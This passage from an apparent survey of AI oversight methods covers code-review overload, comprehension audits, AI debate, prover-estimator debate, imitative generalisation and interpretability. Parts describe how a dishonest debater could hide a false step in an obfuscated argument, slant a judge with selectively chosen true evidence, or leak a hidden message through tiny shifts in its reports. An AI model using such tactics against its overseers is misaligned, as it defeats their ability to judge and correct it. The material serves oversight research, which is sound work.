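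Even experts could not follow some of the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who saw that one of his favourite problems had been solved and tried to read the paper. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The paper may just have been badly written, so this isn't clear evidence that the model knew something beyond human understanding, but the effect on a reviewer with limited time is much the same.

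Machine checking also leaves a gap, because Lean verifies only the formal version of a proof, and a reader of the paper has to trust that the two match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and finds that they do not match. For example, one lemma in OpenAI's paper is stronger than the statement the code proves. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI said that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader who relied on the Lean check would probably have been right about the theorem, but would have accepted reasoning that Lean had never checked.

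Formal checking can be a large job too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a problem about distances between points, which took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that also had to be formalised. In late October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but did not release it. Hindustan Times reported that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced of the proof before publishing it.

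The objection largely succeeds for theorems, provided people confirm that the formal statement matches what they want proved. But the overseer of the SmartVault can't state "the diamond will still be on the pedestal" as a theorem without a trustworthy mathematical model of the vault, the camera and the thieves. The physicists looking at Christiano's accelerator have no agreed theory from which to prove anything about the design. In most fields reviewers have to judge whether a model's assumptions about the world are true, but a proof checker takes those assumptions as given.

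### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

Software companies are one place to observe what happens when AI output outgrows human review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before the author merges it into the product.

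He and his co-authors obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect on output, they compared each developer's monthly number of pull requests before and after that developer started using AI tools. They accounted for company-wide trends by comparing these developers with colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They also tracked who reviewed the code. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

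| Measure | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a review that includes a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If each reviewer had kept reviewing at the old rate, people would have covered about 43 per cent of the pull requests. They covered 68 per cent, but mostly by approving more of them without comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The researchers conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster.

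Some of the study's results don't fit the view that review fell behind with bad consequences. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, and developers didn't follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. If overworked reviewers had been letting many more faults through, developers should have had to undo or repair more changes. After allowing for size, AI-written pull requests were also just as likely to receive a human review as others by the same author in the same month. After the company set its target, they attracted about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging.

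One possible explanation is that the automated reviewers caught the faults. Much of the earlier human review may also have caught few faults anyway, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues say that counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and that the company may have applied its AI label more often to safer changes. They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality but could not rule out that quality had suffered. They studied only one company, which had unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects, and they regard its gains in output as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

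The study is good evidence that experts can have too many changes to review, but it offers little evidence that they lack the knowledge to review them, because the company's programmers could presumably have understood most of the changes if they had had the time. It also supports the premise that review is losing ground in one respect, since the company chose less thorough review over slower output.

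### Auditing a sample

An overseer who can't review everything might still review enough. Banks, for example, check whether their procedures work without recounting every transaction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI companies, in which auditors would sample pieces of research and test whether the people responsible understand them.

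The auditors, who should be independent of the company, would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would study it without telling the people who made it, then call them to a meeting at short notice. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and last perhaps ninety minutes. The contributors could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one of them would have to show that they had understood it when they approved it. The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution until its staff had fixed the gap in their understanding. After repeated fails, the whole unit could lose its permission to release anything.

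A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction $f$ of contributions would fail, and an audit recognises a failure with probability $d$, the chance that $n$ random audits reveal at least one is

$$1 - (1 - fd)^n$$

Bodkin and colleagues assume that an audit always recognises a failure, so $d$ is 1. On that assumption, if a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. For the same chance, auditors need 90 audits if 5 per cent of contributions would fail, and about 4,600 if one in a thousand would. Auditors who recognise only one failure in five need 90 audits even when a quarter of contributions would fail. If they lack the concepts to recognise any failure, $d$ is zero and no number of audits is enough.

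Bodkin and his co-authors are mainly concerned with volume, which they expect to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They looked for signs of this in pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, much as before. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other code. For accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from about half to below 30 per cent.

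Those figures suggest that reviewers paid less attention, but they don't prove it. The rate of comments could fall because changes have become longer, and some of the code in the second group may have come from AI tools that left no trace. The drop for the automated accounts is also smaller, at about 40 per cent, among projects active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues treat such numbers as a guide to where auditors should look.

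Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time. Even a successful pilot would not address the accelerator problem, because the proposal exempts the inner workings of models. Contributors would have to explain thoroughly how they designed and built a system, but not the root causes of its behaviour, since no one in the industry could. A team could therefore get full marks after training a model whose knowledge nobody shares. The audits would help catch careless or sabotaged research by checking whether people understand the process that produced the model, but they would not equip those people to judge the model's decisions.

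### Waiting for review

The remaining premise concerns competition. Christiano and colleagues considered not building systems that use predicted results to choose plans humans can't understand, but they feared that if such systems turned out to be very effective, someone would have strong incentives to build and deploy them even at significant risk. They therefore insist that oversight add little to a system's cost, because a method that doubles the cost gives no protection against competitors who don't use it.

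The best objection is that societies already make people wait. A drug company can't sell a new medicine before regulators have assessed it, and nuclear operators have to pass examinations. Following these rules is slow and expensive, but it puts a company at little disadvantage if its rivals have to follow them too. The objection holds where the rules apply, but a developer in a country without them would still gain an advantage by not waiting. The rule-makers would also have to decide what reviewers need to understand before they may approve anything.

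In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act sets such a rule for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
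- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

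These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

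*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers can intervene effectively only if they understand enough to recognise when they should and have the power to do so. Otherwise an organisation may make them responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 does not specify well how much overseers must understand. It refers to the system's capacities and limitations, but does not expressly require overseers to know the reasons for each decision. A loan officer might know that a scoring model is accurate for salaried applicants and unreliable for people who have just started a business. The officer could arguably meet the standard without being able to explain why the model turned down a particular applicant, and would then be relying on the model's past accuracy with similar applicants.

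## Debate and other AI help for the overseer

An overseer who can't judge a decision alone might be able to do so with help from other AI systems. In Leike's example, a model gives a simple form of this help by pointing to a faulty line of code. In 2018 researchers proposed three more ambitious methods: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. They wanted these methods to keep working when AI systems know more than the people who judge them, a goal known as scalable oversight.

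### How the methods work

Suppose a power company wants an AI to write maintenance plans for a power station. Each plan is hundreds of pages long, and no engineer can tell from reading it whether it is good.

Amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed, starts with a model that can answer only easy questions. An engineer splits a harder question about the plan into easier ones, gives these to copies of the model and combines their answers. The developers then train the model to produce this combined answer directly, and the engineer uses copies of the improved model to answer even harder questions. If each question splits into three and the process runs for ten rounds, the final model imitates the combined result of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, small answers, though no person has to look at more than a few of them at once.

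Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for outputs that people can't score unaided. Developers first train assistants for narrower jobs that people can score, such as finding where a maintenance plan breaks a safety rule. Engineers then use these assistants to score whole plans. A reward model learns to predict the engineers' scores, and the developers train the planner on those predictions. The planner can later help people evaluate something harder.

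Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The debater who wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, a call to a library of ready-made code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from it. The judge then only has to look up which version the program uses.

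If debaters halve the disputed part of an argument in each round, they can narrow a million steps to one in twenty rounds. Irving and his co-authors proved that, in an idealised debate, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far beyond what the judge could work out alone.

All three methods assume that a hard question breaks into parts a person can judge, and that the verdicts on those parts together answer the question. Experiments from 2020 give some reason to doubt this even for ordinary arguments. William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

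### A pattern from ten million cases

Suppose the maintenance plan calls for shutting down a turbine immediately, at great expense. The debater defending the plan points to a recording of the turbine's vibration and claims to recognise the pattern from ten million other recordings. It has learned from them which turbines go on to fail, but it can give no further reason.

The judge can check much of this. With access to the training data, they can count the recordings. They can also test the model on recordings that the developers kept out of training, without telling it what happened to the turbines. If it forecasts 460 out of 500 correctly, it can evidently pick up something real. The opposing debater might point out that only 40 of the 500 recordings came from turbines of the same make as this one, and that the model got just 24 of those right. The judge can confirm this by sorting the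 recordings, and it is a good reason to hesitate.

But the judge can't check whether this turbine is an exception, or whether the pattern will still hold after the station changes how it runs its turbines. They can't even check that the recording shows the pattern unless the debater can state a rule that other people can apply. An engineer could check whether the vibration has a peak at a certain frequency, but if the model combines thousands of slight regularities, no short list of such checks will show whether the turbine is about to fail.

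The opponent might also claim to recognise a pattern that points the other way. The judge then has two hunches and no smaller question that would decide between them, and can only compare the two models' track records on the held-out cases.

Amplification can help once somebody has thought of the pattern. Ten million copies of a model could each look at one recording and report whether it shows the pattern and whether the turbine failed. But gradient descent can find patterns that nobody has thought of. Christiano helped devise both amplification and debate, yet he expected that models would eventually learn things that neither method would uncover. If "gradient descent is more efficient than science" in some domain, an overseer who relies on these methods will be judging a system that has learned things no team of people and assistants would have found by asking each other questions. One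 proposed response, imitative generalisation, is to search for a readable statement of what the data supports and give it to people to use.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can also fail when every step of an argument is easy to understand. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. Halving the argument in each round no longer helps, because the honest debater doesn't know which half to attack.

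Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments. In her example, a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know from a quick mathematical test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. So the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which.

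In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the program in the earlier example, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of code works. This would lose most of debate's appeal, because debaters could no longer go straight to the disputed point.

### Prover-estimator debate

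Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a different protocol in 2025, and in July 2026 they published a corrected version after finding an error in the main theorem. One debater, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely various claims are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
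2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator says how likely each combination of true and false claims is. If these figures imply a different probability for the main question, the prover gains or loses depending on whether it named the right direction.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for that claim. The stakes rise in each round.
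5. When a claim is small enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict replaces the estimator's figures.

The estimator can beat the thousand-step argument without finding the false step. It assigns probabilities as if exactly one step is false and every step is equally likely to be the false one. Each step then has a 99.9% chance of being true, but the argument as a whole is certain to fail. The prover has to pick a step where the estimator is wrong, and will almost always pick a true one. The estimate for that step is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover gets almost no reward.

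Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the prover's average reward. For an argument that goes $d$ levels deep, an honest prover can get at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any estimator on nearly all questions, provided its argument meets two conditions. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

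where $\eta$ is an error that can be made small by giving the estimator more computation. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one could, even if nobody can find the flaws in its arguments.

The honest prover must be able to answer every smaller question that its argument raises, and the argument must be stable, which $\rho$ measures. If each part of the argument is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim becomes doubtful only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof with a thousand essential steps, $\rho$ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step is enough to overturn the conclusion.

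A dishonest estimator can exploit an unstable argument. If the argument has a thousand steps and all are true, the estimator can claim that one is false and give each a 99.9% chance of being true. The honest prover then has nothing substantial to point to, just like the dishonest prover in the earlier case. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest that debaters could prove mathematical steps in Lean and use the protocol for less exact claims.

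The guarantee also has practical limits. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts at each level. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the prover can divide its argument into only a few parts at a time. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers is also small, about 0.004 with $\rho$ at 4 and three levels. The theorem also assumes that the person's final verdict is correct.

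In the turbine case, the protocol would help with the claim that the model was right about most of a million held-out recordings, because that claim is stable and a person can check one recording at a time. It would not help with the claim that this particular turbine is about to fail if the only support is a pattern that nobody can divide into parts. The prover would then have no argument of the kind that the theorem covers.

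### Experiments with human and AI judges

Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser is right only half the time.

Two studies from 2024 shaped much of the later work. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly with debate and 60% without help, while weaker AI judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. Debaters could often settle a point by quoting the story, but a debater who relies on ten million recordings has no such passage to quote.

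In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate gave better results than consultancy on all of them. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge could see everything relevant but was less skilled than the debaters.

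Newer experiments come closer to the overseer's problem because the judges lack knowledge of the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. They were right 70.1% of the time with debate. AI judges told to adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time.

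It is less clear how much debate helps weak AI judges in general. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps when a weak model scores a stronger model's answers for training after seeing a critic's comments on them. The paper also summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all the methods did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

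By contrast, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that debate helps only the human judges. These judges weren't experts in the topics, and the researchers measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant sub-topics before the debate, which gives direct evidence of what they didn't know. The judges in the two studies had different tasks, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. But if people learn more from a debate than weak models do, experiments that use weak models in place of people may underestimate the value of debate.

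All these experiments need someone who knows the right answer. Researchers call the usual design sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between that of a non-expert judge and an expert whose answers serve as the standard. The design can show whether debate brings a layperson closer to an expert, but not whether it works for knowledge that no expert has. To test that, experimenters could ask judges about events that haven't happened yet, such as which turbines will fail next year, and score their answers afterwards.

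### Evaluators who expect the system to be right

In practice, an overseer often knows which answer the system prefers and has good reason to think it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position by asking them questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, which most of them knew little about. The participants knew that most, but not all, of the AI's answers were correct. The actual share was 75%.

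In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had read arguments for both answers beforehand, much like a one-round debate. They did no better overall than the other half, but they were more often right when the model was wrong. On average, a conversation multiplied the odds participants gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

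The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. This half scored 73% and the others 74%. A separate group of ten people who researched without any AI help also scored 73%, and two of them did better than any of the 106 freelancers.

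After doing their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some of them were paid an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants took evidence for any of the model's statements as support for its final answer. Someone who confirms the model's definition of a legal term may become surer of its verdict on the case, though the mistake could be elsewhere. Similarly, an engineer might confirm that the model trained on ten million recordings and become too ready to shut down the turbine.

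Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked with a model outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, those who had longer conversations were less likely to answer correctly. One likely explanation is that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so the advantage shrinks as models learn more.

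The two studies tested simple kinds of help. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions in the second study were likely to be useful. A full debate might help more, but Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than when they consulted a modern frontier model that argues for the answer it prefers.

### Honest but slanted debate

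A judge may reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants to blame the maintenance crew can win by choosing true evidence of damage that also suggests neglect. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but may also start to believe that the crew is at fault, a claim nobody has argued for or tested.

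Holland and his co-authors analyse this mathematically for a type of debate in which one debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation and the other looks for errors. Both estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the second debater has to tolerate small differences. The first can use this tolerance to shift every report up or down by a small amount $\Delta$, depending on a hidden yes-or-no message. The information revealed about the message grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, until little remains to reveal. Small shifts hardly change the first debater's chance of winning.

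This guarantee applies only when the shifts are below about 0.04 percentage points, so a debater would need a very long debate to reveal much this way. Choosing which true facts to mention is probably the more serious danger in practice, but the theorem doesn't measure it.

Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the second debater also checks the average error over the last $W$ reports. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a steady shift remains, so checking 100 reports together can reveal a shift about ten times smaller than checking one can. With this check, an honest debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater who keeps shifting its reports by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. The check gives the judge extra work, and nobody has yet tried it in an experiment.

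### Deliberation as interactive proof

If people are too easily persuaded by a system they believe to be competent, they could decide in advance what would count as evidence. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a person questions a single AI system about a fixed claim. Clarifications can guide the person's questions, but only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count towards acceptance.

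Their main example is a conference schedule that the system claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists all $J$ requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then repeatedly picks one at random and compares it with the records. If the schedule has a conflict, each correctly performed check has at least a $1/J$ chance of finding it. If the organiser performs a check correctly with probability at least $c$, a schedule with a conflict passes it with probability at most

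$$\bar{q} = 1 - \frac{c}{J}$$

The organiser rejects the schedule after one failed check and accepts it after $n$ passes, with $n$ large enough that $\bar{q}^{\,n}$ is at most the risk they will tolerate. Even persuasive answers from the system can't raise that risk, provided $c$ holds for every answer it might give.

With 100 requirements, a 90% chance of performing each check correctly and a tolerated risk of 5%, the organiser needs 332 random checks to pass. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if the organiser's mistakes are independent, would miss a lone conflict 1% of the time. Random checks are more useful when a false claim would fail many of the possible checks. Longer reviews also make the organiser more likely to reject a good schedule by mistake.

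The protocol depends on having a suitable list of checks. An organiser can list every requirement a schedule must meet, but engineers have no such list for the claim that a turbine is about to fail. Zhang and colleagues state that they do not claim to draw out a model's latent knowledge, and they exclude tasks for which the evidence is unavailable.

The researchers haven't tested the protocol on people, but they ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another more freely, without the prescribed checks. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet had never changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the remaining questions. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of cases, depending on the instructions.

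The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims, and so challenged only those it partly understood.

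## Putting learned knowledge into a form people can read

No engineer can study ten million vibration recordings, but one might be able to use a few pages of notes that capture what the recordings show. In 2020 Christiano proposed having a computer search for such notes, an idea he called learning the prior. Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

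Imitative generalisation is a proposal for handling distribution shift. Developers train a network on cases whose answers they know, then use it on cases that may be of a different kind. How the network generalises to the new cases depends partly on quirks of the training method. A person who had studied the same training cases would also use their other knowledge to judge which patterns are likely to hold in the new ones. The proposal tries to let people make that judgement even when there are far too many cases for anyone to study.

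Let $D$ be the set of cases with known answers, where each case $x$ has a correct label $y$, and let $z$ be a possible set of notes. The search looks for

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} \Big[ \log \text{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, z) \Big]$$

$\text{Prior}(z)$ is the probability a person gives to the notes $z$ before seeing the data $D$. $P(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability they give to label $y$ for case $x$ if they assume the notes are true. By Bayes' rule, $z^{*}$ is the set of notes this person would find most probable if they could learn from all of $D$.

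A search needs far more of these judgments than people can supply, so developers train models to predict them:

1. People judge how plausible various notes are, and a model learns to predict their judgments.
2. People read some notes, look at a case and judge how likely each label is. Another model learns to predict these judgments.
3. A program searches for the notes with the highest total. As it moves on to new kinds of notes, people supply fresh judgments and the developers retrain both models.
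4. People use the winning notes to label a random sample of the new cases, and a model that imitates them labels the rest.

In practice, people would compare two sets of notes, or two labels, instead of giving exact probabilities. They need to consider only one case at a time. The models imitate people only on the kinds of cases people have already judged, so no network has to generalize to unfamiliar kinds of cases on its own.

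### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people who label them know what dogs are but can't tell all the breeds apart. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow, but in the new photographs, some huskies are on grass.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs, 100 of huskies on snow and 900 of other breeds on other ground. The table compares three possible sets of notes, using invented numbers and natural logarithms.

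| Notes | Log prior | Log likelihood of the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −5 | −51.3 | −56.3 |
| A photograph shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white | −20 | −51.3 | −71.3 |
| One photograph in ten shows a husky | −1 | −325.1 | −326.1 |

People give each correct label a probability of 95 per cent whether they use the notes about wolves or the notes about white pixels, so the log likelihood is $1000 \times \ln 0.95$, or −51.3, for both. The notes about wolves score higher because people found them more plausible to begin with. The difference of 15 makes them about 3.3 million times as probable as the notes about white pixels. The notes in the last row are the most plausible of all, but they score lower than the notes about wolves because they hardly help anyone label a photograph.

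People can use the winning notes to recognise a husky on grass. A network trained directly on the photographs might rely on white pixels instead. Barnes sees no reason to expect ordinary training to favour the rule about wolves.

The photographs can still outweigh the human prior, because the prior enters the total only once, while every photograph adds a term to the log likelihood. Suppose snow is slightly easier to judge than likeness to a wolf, so that people using the notes about white pixels give each correct label a probability of 97 per cent. The log likelihood for those notes rises to −30.5 and their total to −50.5, which is now higher than the total for the notes about wolves.

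Better notes could solve this, but only if the search finds them. They might explain that huskies look like wolves and that all the huskies in this collection are on snow. With a log prior of −8 and the same 97 per cent, these notes would score −38.5, and readers would know not to expect snow in other photographs.

Barnes admits that nobody needs this method for dogs, because people could buy a guide to the breeds or write their own from the labelled photographs. The method becomes useful when the connection between cases and labels is too complicated for people to work out from examples, but such a connection is probably also hard to put into notes.

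### Text or an annotated network

Notes written as ordinary text are easy to read, but good ones are hard to search for because text can't be improved in steps as tiny as those gradient descent can make to a model's weights. Barnes suggests that people could propose notes and a model could learn to imitate how they do it. The notes might also be far too long for one person to read, but debate or amplification could help people find the relevant parts.

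She thinks a bigger problem is that words may be a very inefficient way to convey some knowledge. People learn to recognise a dog breed much faster from pictures than from a description, and writing down everything a vision model has learned about images would take an extremely long text. Diagrams might help with dogs, because people are good at seeing. It is less clear what would help with protein folding, which AlphaFold understands intuitively far better than any human does, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

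The notes could instead be a neural network with a written label on each of its parts, such as "neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears." The program would adjust the weights and the labels together, starting from a network already trained on the photographs.

To show the advantage, Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the pictures. Using text alone, they would have to calculate where the edges are in each image, pixel by pixel. With a labelled network, they could run it and learn that the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat have all responded, without needing to know how the ear detector works.

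But they would need to know that it really detects ears. A snow detector mislabeled "husky" fits the training photographs just as well as a real husky detector. People have to catch the mistake using their prior beliefs, which should make it implausible to them that a husky detector would respond to whiteness alone, with no contribution from ears or fur. They can notice this only where they understand how the parts fit together. Barnes says it isn't clear what kind of labels would let a person access everything the network knows, or judge whether that knowledge is plausible.

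*Notes on Learning the Prior* recounts that Christiano first imagined notes much larger than any neural network, such as a library that another model would summarise. About a year later he thought the notes would have to reflect the structure of the network that developers would otherwise have trained. In 2022 Irving went further and said the notes would likely end up being the network's weights.

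The notes must also be good enough for the final model to compete with a network trained directly on the data. The final model imitates people who have read the notes, so it can do no better than they would. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia, which would give better answers than most people could manage unaided. But the directly trained network might still be more accurate, and it would take fewer resources to train. Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

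### Microscope AI and Flint's reply

If the notes are going to resemble a trained network anyway, developers could train the network first and then try to read it. Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, called this approach Microscope AI. As Hubinger interprets it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), developers would train a model to predict data but never let it act. Researchers would examine what the model had learned, and people would use those insights to make their own decisions. Olah liked to explain the idea by contrasting Google Translate with an imaginary tool that would give people access to all the knowledge of language inside Google Translate.

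Barnes explains that this would be safer because nobody would have to deploy a system that pursues goals, and people could inspect each piece of knowledge before using it. As a small example of how it might work, she cites images Olah's team published showing what makes each important neuron in several vision networks respond. The team's members learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from looking at these images.

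Olah believed that people could eventually turn a whole network into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, because weak ones rely on confused versions of the concepts they need. He expected their concepts to stay sharp beyond roughly human level but become alien to people. Hubinger thought an overseer with AI help might still understand those concepts.

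According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. As with expert review, people would have to wait until they understood a result. Hubinger thought developers might still manage with microscopes for quite a while if interpretability tools were very good and the leading group was far ahead of the next. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that it may be possible to understand AI systems' inner workings before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

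Alex Flint gave a more general argument for understanding in *Reply to Paul Christiano on inaccessible information*. He imagined a world where people have machine learning but have never discovered Newton's laws. Astronomers train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it predicts the planets' positions accurately far into the future. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, but nobody can read the laws off its weights.

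The astronomers could also train the model to describe what is going on. But they don't know the laws, so they can only reward descriptions that are short and sound plausible, and they may end up with a model that is good at sounding plausible. Flint concluded that people have to see how a model works to know whether it is honest. He found Christiano's argument a compelling case against developing AI by searching for whatever scores well. He pointed out that engineers design aeroplanes, railways and microwave ovens, and use search at most for some components.

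Christiano replied that search was far outperforming design in AI. He hoped that AI systems might one day do the designing, which would let design benefit from large amounts of computing power too. Until then, he wanted to prepare for a world that relies on search.

Another commenter argued that even if engineers understand every part of a new AI system, they can no longer be sure what it knows once it reads a book, because it then contains knowledge that nobody put there. Flint agreed that even a well-designed system would probably search for explanations of what it observes. An overseer who understood the design would therefore know how the system learns, but would still need a way to read what it has learned.

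### Teaching grandmasters

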